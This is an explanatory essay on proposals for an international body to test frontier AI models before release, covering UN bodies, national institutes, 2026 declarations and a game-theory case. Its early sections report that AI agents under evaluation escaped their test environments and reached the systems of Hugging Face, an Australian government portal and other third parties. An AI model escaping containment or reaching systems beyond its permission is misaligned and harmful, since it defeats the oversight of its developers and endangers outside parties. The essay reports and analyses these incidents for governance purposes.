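# Should an international body test frontier AI models before release? The debate, and the case against panels that can only advise

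## Frontier models, pre-release tests and the bodies that exist today

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test them for dangerous abilities before the public can use them. The companies mostly run these pre-release evaluations themselves or invite outsiders to run them on the companies' terms. In 2026, heads of government, scientists and some of the companies' leaders called for an international institution to check the models too. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna agency whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

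No international body exists to test frontier AI models before release. The United Nations has a panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly created in 2025 to report on AI every year, and a conference where governments discuss the panel's findings. The panel is advisory, so it can publish findings but cannot demand access to a model, trigger a procedure or bind anyone. Much of the debate is about whether an advisory panel is enough and, if not, which powers a stronger body would need and which states would grant them.

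### What makes a model "frontier"

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract. Last year's frontier model may no longer qualify this year, but lawmakers need a fixed threshold, and they have mostly based it on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's legislators set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The European Union presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, so a model between the two figures falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. This measure is attractive because a company can estimate it before running any tests, but it is a weak guide to what the model can do.

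The alternative is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra duties or restrictions begin. OpenAI already rates its own models against two such levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* On 30 November 2026 the company proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as one of the common measures, according to A News's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. At a perplexity of 10, the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a low score does not show whether the model can break into a bank, and OpenAI wants other evaluations used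 alongside it.

### Four moments in a model's life

A hypothetical company in California is building a model called Larch. The company first trains Larch, using computers for some months to adjust the billions of numbers, or weights, that make up the model.

Next, the company's engineers use Larch internally, often as an agent, which is a model with tools (a browser, a command line, some passwords) that takes many steps without a person approving each one. Some of this work may help build Larch's successor.

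Next, the company may release the model only to customers it has chosen. In OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, the companies verify who the users are, monitor them and can cut off their access.

Public release is the last step. The company can still switch Larch off afterwards if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

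People who speak of testing "before release" usually mean before public release, but several incidents in 2026 happened earlier. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, though a government review later found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Anthropic reported that systems under evaluation had reached third parties' systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. Biometric Update points out that all of this happened during testing, before any customer had the systems. An inspector allowed to see Larch only in the week before its public release would have come too late to prevent incidents like these.

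Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has reached a similar conclusion. His outline for legislation, also of 30 November, would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also suggests making companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He added that Anthropic had delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September.

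Public release still matters for a different danger, criminal misuse. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in a November paper that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat environment before anyone has committed an offence with it. A criminal who wants Larch's help with an intrusion has to wait until he can get access to it, but an agent that escapes from a test environment can do harm before release. The right time for a check therefore depends on which danger it is meant to address.

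### Four jobs

Somebody who calls for "an IAEA for AI" may have any of four jobs in mind.

Describing the science means gathering the published research and writing a report on the conclusions it supports about AI models in general. This doesn't require access to Larch.

Testing a particular model, say Larch, means running the model itself, ideally with access that ordinary users lack, such as a version without the filters that block harmful requests. The result might be that Larch broke into 12 of 40 practice networks.

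Setting standards means agreeing which tests count, how to run them and what results should worry people. Without standards, a result of 12 out of 40 is hard to interpret, and testers in Tokyo and London may get different numbers for the same model.

A release decision can be yes, no, or yes with conditions. The company makes this decision unless a rule of release approval applies, in which case it may not release Larch until a named authority agrees.

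An expert panel can describe the science if it has funding and access to published research. To test Larch, it would need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. To block Larch's release, it would need legal force even if the company cooperated with testing. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, separated two of these functions when he proposed a UN convention on AI in September. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, for technical standards, and to the IAEA for verification, in which an outside party checks that a state or company has done what it declared or promised. Other proposals separate the functions less clearly, and "oversight" may refer to any of them.

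### Who does the jobs today

| Body | What it is | What it can do about Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety team | Staff of the company that builds the model | Tests Larch first and rates its dangers; the company's managers then decide on release |
| Private evaluators such as METR | METR is a Californian non-profit that measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete on its own | Test Larch if the company lets them |
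| National AI institutes | Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Test Larch, normally by agreement with the company; cannot refuse it a release |
| EU AI Office | The part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models | Can demand documents, evaluate Larch and seek its restriction or withdrawal in the EU; gives no approval in advance |
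| UN Scientific Panel | The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity | May discuss published research on Larch in a yearly report or a short brief |
| International AI Safety Report | A review of the research by experts from many countries under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain | May discuss published research on Larch |
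| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | A UN conference of governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Gives delegates a place to talk about Larch |

In this table, the company both tests the model and judges the results. Larch's raters work for the company that wants to sell it, and each company writes its own criteria for whom to trust with a limited release. Outside testers reduce the problem but don't remove it, because most of them see only what the company shows them. Amodei's outline would put independent evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access", which implies that evaluators don't already have it.

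The AI Office has the strongest legal powers over a model of any body in the table, but its authority covers only the European market. Larch's own government has weaker powers. California's law imposes binding duties on the company, while the federal process, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests that the design of a federal regulator for frontier models was still undecided in July 2026. By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly had a plan for their own body, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers police themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

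Internationally, the UN Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report describe the science. Some standards are also written at that level, and the ITU's security standards group has gone from eight work items on AI agents to 25 within a year. These standards specify how an agent should prove its identity or what records it should leave, but governments still have to decide who must follow them and what happens to those who don't.

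No global body tests particular models or decides whether they are released. The Panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the Global Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body. The Panel's assessments synthesise and analyse existing research, so if the company keeps its test results on Larch private and no outsider publishes any, the Panel has nothing to assess about that model.

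The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of national institutes, is the closest existing body to an international tester. Governments, developers and researchers who met in Paris in November agreed to draw on its work for a common evaluation framework, as ABC Color reported in *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Its members can compare methods and run joint exercises, but the network has no right to enter any company and no authority over releases.

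A single national government, by contrast, can already cut off access to a model worldwide. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Users abroad had no body of their own to appeal to, and the evidence behind the order remained in question.

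### From 2023 to December 2026

- May and June 2023: OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that he favoured the idea of such an agency, and later that year he convened an advisory body on AI.
- September 2024: UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, from which the mandate for the Global Dialogue comes.
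- 26 August 2025: the General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, in resolution 79/325.
- February 2026: the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which with Paraguay voted against, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.
- 6–7 July 2026: the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva and the Panel presented its first report. Delegations came from 163 countries by the count in Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). One of the Dialogue's chairs put the figure at 170, as Donmez (2026) reported in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*.
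- 21 September 2026: leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an international institution. Neither the United States nor China signed. A day later Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).
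- 23 September 2026: the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: governments and companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable and no sanctions, as Libnanews noted in *International security of the AI* (2026).
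- 23 November 2026: at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to agree on a framework for managing AI risks within a year. There was no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing, Berliner Zeitung found in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.
- 24–25 November 2026: an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the Panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, as EconoTimes reported in *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The full Assembly is to vote in December, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).
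- 30 November 2026: Amodei's outline included government authority to block models that independent testing finds unsafe. That would be a form of release approval, but under national legislation.
- 15 December 2026: the General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI, which Biometric Update describes as a way to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. The Panel's and the Dialogue's own terms do not come up for review until 2027 or 2028, though any member state may put a resolution to the Assembly before then.

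## What the proposed international bodies would be allowed to do

Most of the "watchdogs" and "regulators" proposed for frontier AI in 2026 would have no power to stop a company from releasing a model. They would write standards, collect accident reports or call governments together, and a national government would still have to act. A few proposals include the power to refuse a release or order a halt, though in some it isn't clear that an international body would hold that power.

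From weakest to strongest, the proposed powers are to:

- publish findings about AI models, or a record of what has gone wrong with them;
- set standards for how companies test and contain models;
- test a model such as Larch, or check somebody else's tests of it, and report the result;
- certify that Larch, its developer or its developer's country meets the standards;
- approve or refuse Larch's release;
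- order a halt, which could stop Larch's training as well as its sale.

A body that can only test models leaves the decision to release them to the company or its government. A certificate has force only if someone else requires it, for example a country that bars uncertified models from its market. A refusal to allow release binds the company directly. This ranking is rough, because a standard can matter a great deal once national law makes it compulsory, and an order to halt has little effect on a state that ignores it.

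### The designs of 2023

Researchers had studied most of these options before heads of government considered them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert consensus on risks and opportunities. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards and help countries apply them, and it might also monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to the technology. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers and engineers together to work on making models safe.

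The UN Scientific Panel does roughly what Ho and colleagues wanted their commission to do. Their proposed governance organisation is closest to what heads of government asked for in 2026, but even for that body, they described monitoring only as a possibility.

In the same year, Maas and Villalobos reviewed the literature in *International AI Institutions* and found seven institutional models: building scientific consensus; building political consensus and norms; coordinating policy and regulation; enforcing standards or restrictions; stabilisation and emergency response; joint research; and distributing AI's benefits and access to it. Release approval would fit best under enforcement. Several of the others, such as building scientific consensus, don't require anyone to examine a company's unreleased AI model, so an "international body for AI" would not necessarily test models. Maas and Villalobos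 sorted institutions by purpose, and bodies with the same purpose can have very different powers. An enforcement body might fine a company itself, or it might only report a violation and leave the punishment to its member states.

Governments reached some agreements in those years, including the G7's Hiroshima principles and a Council of Europe convention on AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that many researchers thought these agreements insufficient because advanced AI still faced less oversight than other high-risk sectors.

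### Recording failures and setting standards

On 13 October 2026, scientists worried about models escaping from their test environments published an open letter calling for an international body. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the textbook author Stuart Russell. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* put the total at 463 signatories from 34 countries, while other outlets reported "around" or "more than" 400.

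The letter proposes that organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should by default keep them off all outside networks (air gapping). An air-gapped Larch could not browse the web or reach a customer's server, so its developer would soon want an exception. The international body would set the standards for exceptions by standardising methods of containment and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend) that are good enough to let a model go online. Developers would also have to report containment failures to the body, which would record them, and the reports would eventually become public.

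If Larch broke out during a test, then, its developer would report the escape and the body would log it. The three recommendations give the body no say over whether Larch goes on sale. This fits the signatories' purpose, because a rule about public release would come too late to prevent an escape during testing. Nichols (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that David Lie of the University of Toronto, a signatory, described the concern as models breaking containment during testing.

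The registry would need a law behind it, though. Companies have reasons to keep embarrassing failures private, and the signatories consider voluntary commitments inadequate, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An international body could not impose a reporting duty on a Californian company unless American lawmakers gave the duty legal force. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks from AI. He may be right, but that would be a poor reason to oppose a registry, since engineers in other fields learn from such records.

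The Paris Call of 9 November also covers standards and publication, without creating a new body. Six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations signed it. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models that escape control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository. It could hold test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

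A common format would make results from different testers easier to compare, but the public repository would include only "non-sensitive" material. It would probably lack many of the tests that matter most for a release decision, because their details would often help an attacker.

Under the Paris Call, national authorities establish or recognise the safety standards and oversee compliance with them. If Larch failed, any legal response would come from its home government or from countries where the company wanted to sell it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies also committed to shutting down their own systems when things go wrong, but describes the means of enforcement as unclear. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacks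 teeth. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists "verification" among its urgent priorities, alongside transparency, incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version leaves it out. Listing verification as a priority does not commit anyone to inspections, but the stronger proposals depend on it.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that the United States would lead. It could have wide influence because many of the companies building frontier models are American and sell the same models everywhere. But other countries would be relying on standards set under American leadership and would still need their own laws to keep a model out.

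### Verifying, and calling states together

The best-known proposal of the year is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. The launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, which matches the 22 political leaders counted by Hindustan Times (2026). They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also counted 20 countries and the Commission, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The text remains open to more leaders.

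The leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure countries in every region have access to trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

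The leaders use the word "mandatory" in their request to companies, but they name no authority that would make the tests compulsory and don't say what should happen if a model does badly. A company could adopt a protocol requiring its staff to test Larch, then release the model despite a bad result, without violating anything in the text.

The request to UN member states sets out the institution's powers, which do not include refusing a release. The phrase "enable verification" is also vague. It could mean that the institution's own inspectors examine Larch, or that the institution develops methods for national institutes to check one another's work. Stanciuc paraphrased the line as calling for a body to "verify compliance", which is a stronger claim than the leaders made. Støre himself compared the institution to the IAEA, Anews reported, which suggests he had inspections in mind.

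The power to convene states is unusual. Suppose governments agree on a threshold, such as a model being able to break into a well-defended bank without human help, and Larch crosses it during testing. Someone, perhaps the company or a national institute, tells the institution, which calls a meeting of states. The delegates hear the evidence and might or might not agree on a joint response. In the meantime, the company could release Larch unless the US government stopped it.

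This would still be more than an advisory-only panel can do. The UN Scientific Panel can publish a warning, but no government has to meet to discuss it. Under the Call, crossing a threshold would start a procedure, and a government that wanted to ignore the danger would have to do so in front of the others. How much this would help depends on details the leaders left to later negotiations. As Hindustan Times pointed out, the Call is not binding, names no thresholds and creates no agency or global testing regime.

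António Guterres endorsed the idea on the day of the launch. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he urged states to explore an institution with the same three functions, in nearly the same words. At the Bridgetown summit two months later, he added a deadline, asking for an agreed framework on AI risks within a year. Such a framework could contain any of the six powers or none.

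### Canada's "technology stability board"

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body in an interview with Bloomberg in mid-September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His model is the Financial Stability Board, which governments set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for dangers to the financial system and recommend responses, but its recommendations do not legally bind its members. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "geotechnology stability board" on the same model in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023.

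Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has described the board's powers in more than one way. On 22 September he said that it would evaluate models before release to make sure they are "aligned" with what they're supposed to do, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. He also said that safe AI would require "global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation". A power to test would put the board in the middle of the ranking. In Nichols's account, the board would *regulate* testing, evaluation and model release, and have a system for reporting incidents. If so, it might be able to keep Larch off the market.

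By 3 December, Solomon was calling the board urgent, and the proposal was still modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). When asked whether the board would definitely be created, he said only that Canada was working with its allies.

An AI board modeled on the Financial Stability Board could not block a release by itself, because that board has no comparable power over banks. But it does publish a yearly list of banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly list models that cross a capability threshold, which would have an effect if enough countries passed laws that refer to the list. Solomon's remarks are compatible with this arrangement, but he has not described it.

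The board would also need access to unreleased models, and a national government can block it. The Trump administration stopped American companies from giving Britain's AISI early access to models for safety testing and lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA. AISI belongs to a close American ally and is among the world's best-known testers. A new board would be in a weaker position unless its founding agreement gave it a right of access and the United States signed it.

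### Certificates and market access

An older proposal, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Noema, 2024), would use trade to enforce standards. Developers of frontier models would first have to show their own national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. An international body would set standards for these national schemes and, over time, check that countries apply them. Members could make access to their markets conditional on compliance.

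In this design, the international body examines the American system for checking Larch and does not rule on Larch itself. If that system is lax, other members can close their markets. A related design, which would certify countries instead of individual models, works in much the same way.

This arrangement is attractive because no government has to let an international body overrule it. The company's home country still makes the decision, and other countries keep the control they already have over their own markets. But the strength of the penalty depends on how much the developer needs those markets. A developer that earns most of its money at home, or works mainly for its own country's military, could accept losing them. Closing a market also does nothing about an agent that escapes from a test environment, because the agent can reach a server abroad without a sales licence.

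### Refusing a release

Hinton has gone further than the letter he signed. In October and November 2026 he proposed that frontier models go through something like drug approval, in which a manufacturer may not sell a product until a regulator agrees. Under such a rule, the company would have to apply before releasing Larch, and could not release it if a test result was bad or missing.

This is full release approval, but the comparison with drugs doesn't settle who would do the approving. The agencies that license medicines are national or, in the European Union, regional, and no world body can forbid the sale of a drug. Governments could approve AI models the same way, with national regulators and no international body that could block a release. Users in a country without a regulator would then depend on decisions made elsewhere, unless their government joined a shared scheme.

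In 2023, OpenAI's leaders came closer to proposing an international power to refuse release than most of the governments did in 2026. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that projects above some threshold of capability or computing power should come under an international authority. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely a company could deploy a system, and set security requirements. The power to limit deployment is partly a power to refuse release, because the authority could allow Larch for a hundred vetted customers and forbid it to everyone else. However, the proposal was meant for superintelligence, and OpenAI's leaders wanted lighter treatment for models below the threshold. The first dispute would be over whether today's frontier models exceed it.

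Amodei's national outline of 30 November would let a government block models that independent testers find unsafe. His proposals to the UN Security Council on 23 September were more modest, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states see what frontier models can do and check that others keep their promises. Finally, he suggested common global standards on testing for loss of control and misuse, with a notification system for incidents that affect global security. Under the national and international proposals together, states could see Larch's test results, but only a national authority could block the model.

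This division is easier to negotiate than an international veto, and it may well be enough for countries that are home to both a capable regulator and a frontier company. It does less for other countries. If one of them learned through the notification system that Larch is dangerous, it could ban the model at home but could not make the US government block it.

### Ordering a halt

The strongest proposed power is to slow the development of frontier models, which would affect a model before anyone had decided to release it. In June 2026 Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that would "make it possible for the world to take coordinated action". Gizmodo reported that the actions they had in mind included such a slowdown, to give safety research and society's defences time to catch up. A week earlier, Anthropic had said that slowing global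 AI development would probably be good if it were possible, citing evidence that AI models were beginning to help build their successors.

In OpenAI's sentence, the world takes the action and the organisation makes it possible. That could mean that the organisation issues orders, or equally that it gives governments enough reliable information about one another's companies that none fears being the only one to slow down. The second kind would need strong powers to verify but no power to command, and it is much easier to imagine states joining it. The heads of government did not go this far in September. As The Straits Times observed, their call does not explicitly ask for a slowdown.

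*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a more definite plan, a treaty that would place developers under strict oversight above a threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and have authority to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Larch's developer might therefore have to stop during training, months before it considered releasing the model. Governments would have to give the existing network of national institutes far more authority.

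### The proposals compared

The table is ordered roughly from the weakest powers to the strongest. The last column covers whether the international body itself could refuse a release, since a national government may be able to do so under any of these proposals.

| Proposal | Who would run it | Main powers | What happens when a model fails | Can the international body refuse a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
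| Paris Call (November 2026) | No new body; national authorities oversee companies | Common evaluation methods, published findings | National authorities or the company respond | No |
| Scientists' letter (October 2026) | A new international body | Containment standards, incident registry | The developer reports the escape and the body records it | No |
| Amodei at the Security Council (September 2026) | States, through shared systems | Testing standards, verification, incident notices | Other states find out | No |
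| Stubb–Støre call (September 2026), with Guterres's support | An institution that UN members would create | Standards, verification, convening states | States meet if the model crosses a threshold | No |
| Technology stability board (September to December 2026) | Canada and its allies | Evaluation before release, recommendations | Not settled | Unclear; accounts differ |
| Market access scheme in Noema (2024) | National authorities, with an international body checking them | Standards, verification, trade penalties | Other countries may close their markets | No |
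| Hinton's drug-style approval (October and November 2026) | A regulator comparable to a drug agency | Release approval | The model stays off the market | Only if states make the regulator international |
| OpenAI's leaders (2023) | An international authority | Inspection, audits, limits on deployment | The authority restricts its use | Yes, above a high threshold |
| OpenAI (June 2026) | An international organisation | Coordinated action, including a slowdown | States may slow development together | Unclear |
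| Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) | A network of AI safety institutes | Audits, pauses in development | The network can order a pause | In effect, by stopping development first |

Press reports often made the weaker proposals sound like the stronger ones. Nichols's headline called the scientists' standards body and registry an "international AI regulator". ChannelNews wrote that the Stubb–Støre text proposes a world regulatory body under the UN, but the leaders had asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution. On a literal reading, a government that opposes a world licensing authority for AI could sign either text. Readers of those reports may think the signatories have already agreed on powers that, for the most part, they would still have to negotiate.

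## Why test internationally, and why states object

Congress could make testing compulsory for Larch without any other country's agreement. Most frontier companies are American, and a US agency with the right legal powers could demand their models, test them and block a release. Anyone who wants an international body has to explain what it would add.

### Harm abroad, tests at home

A model tested in one country can do damage in another. The OpenAI agent that reached Australia's Medicare statistics portal was an American product, and Australians had no say in how OpenAI contained it. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI acting outside human control was a danger no state could contain alone, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

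Australians therefore have a stake in how an American company tests Larch, but that doesn't mean an international body should run the tests. If American testers look for the right dangers and the US government acts on what they find, Australians are protected too, without having to do anything.

A national test can be technically excellent and still protect foreigners too late, because the home government's priorities may differ from those of other countries. In September, White House officials wanted to examine new models and secure American systems before partner countries saw the models. That is reasonable for American officials to want, but suppose Larch finds a flaw in software that hospitals in Ohio and Queensland both use. US agencies could have the Ohio hospitals' software patched before anyone told the hospitals in Queensland. Even a short delay could matter, since a Microsoft executive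 told the Security Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours, EconoTimes reported.

If home governments shared their test results promptly, that would solve most of this. The case for a separate international tester depends on those governments refusing to share, or on other countries being unable to trust what they are told.

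### The state that tests and the state that doesn't

Strict testing takes time and sometimes stops a release, so a government may worry that its companies will lose customers to companies in a laxer country.

Suppose two states each host a frontier company, and each must choose between strict and lax testing. The numbers are invented. The world market is worth 10 points, which the states split evenly if they make the same choice. If only one of them is lax, its company reaches customers sooner and takes 8 points, leaving 2 for the other. Each lax state also causes 2 points of expected harm at home and 2 in the other state, because misuse and escapes cross borders.

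| | State B tests strictly | State B tests laxly |
|---|---|---|
| **State A tests strictly** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **State A tests laxly** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by being lax whatever B does. It gets 6 points instead of 5 if B is strict, and 1 point instead of 0 if B is lax. B's government reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1 point when both could have had 5 by being strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

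The dilemma exists only for some levels of harm. In this example, being lax always gains a state 3 points of business and causes it 2 points of harm at home. If each lax state instead caused 4 points of harm in each country, a state facing a strict rival would get 5 points by being strict and 4 by being lax. Facing a lax rival, it would get −2 by being strict and −3 by being lax. Both states would then test strictly out of self-interest, without a treaty. A government that thinks the harm is near zero also sees no dilemma. Donald Trump dismissed the more alarming warnings about AI in his UN speech in September, so arguments about a race to the bottom are unlikely to persuade him.

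Between the extremes, an international tester could help by making promises believable. State A could offer to stay strict as long as state B does, but only if A can find out what B is doing. A state that cheats gets 6 points instead of 5 in each round that it goes undetected. Once the other state notices and turns lax too, the cheat gets only 1 point a round. A state might gain by cheating if it could stay hidden for years, but not if inspectors would notice at the next release. The inspectors need access for this, but not the power to refuse a release.

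It is hard to say whether strict testing loses much business. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when American export controls took Anthropic's best models offline in June 2026, critics argued that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers valuable time. But suddenly withdrawing models already in use is far more disruptive than a test that a company can plan for. Anthropic says that the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers attacked the safeguards of one of the models, Fable 5, for thousands of hours in the weeks before its launch, and it presented this as a selling point. If customers prefer tested models, the 3 points in the example shrink and may disappear.

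### The other 191 states

Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, asked in July 2026 why two countries should have assurance about frontier models when the other 191 do not. The two are Britain and the United States, whose institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements with the major companies. His count is a little low, because Japan, Singapore, Canada and several others also have institutes, but having an institute does not guarantee a country access to Larch before its launch.

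A country without its own tester has to rely on the company's word or on whatever the British and American governments publish. Those governments have good reasons to leave out details that would help an attacker. They also choose what to test, and a tester in London has little reason to check whether Larch still refuses dangerous requests in Amharic or can break into the payment software of a small central bank.

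Accascina wants the UN to assemble a small standing evaluation unit from what it already has, such as its International Computing Centre, and to invite the companies to extend their British and American agreements to it. The companies would gain a credential they could show to every government, and might avoid negotiating separately with each. He suggests creating the unit through UN80, the UN's current reform programme.

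The UN could start without a treaty, but the plan would rely on voluntary agreements, which a company can honour only while its own government lets it. The unit would also need scarce staff and a lot of computing power, and UN80 began during a cash shortage. Two months after Accascina's article, even AISI, the best-funded government tester in the world, suddenly lost access.

### Losing access: Britain in September

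In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the UK's AISI until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that Politico broke the story and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior US official, who explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model.

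AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either US agencies had finished with it first or the policy was newer than the official implied. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, launched on 1 September, was the first of the company's models that AISI did not get to test in advance, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

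The White House reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who announced the change on 12 October. When asked how long the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The episode that supporters of an international body often cite also counts against their case. The US government cut off access for AISI, a British government body, with a request rather than a legal order. An international tester would also be foreign to the United States, and the White House could make the same request about it. A treaty right of access would offer some protection, but only if the United States had joined the treaty. An administration that wouldn't let its closest ally test first seems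 unlikely to sign one soon.

### Overruling the testers: Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June directive is better evidence that a government may override the testers it already has. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to vetted partners for defensive security work.

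Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter. It required US permission before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they were, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence.

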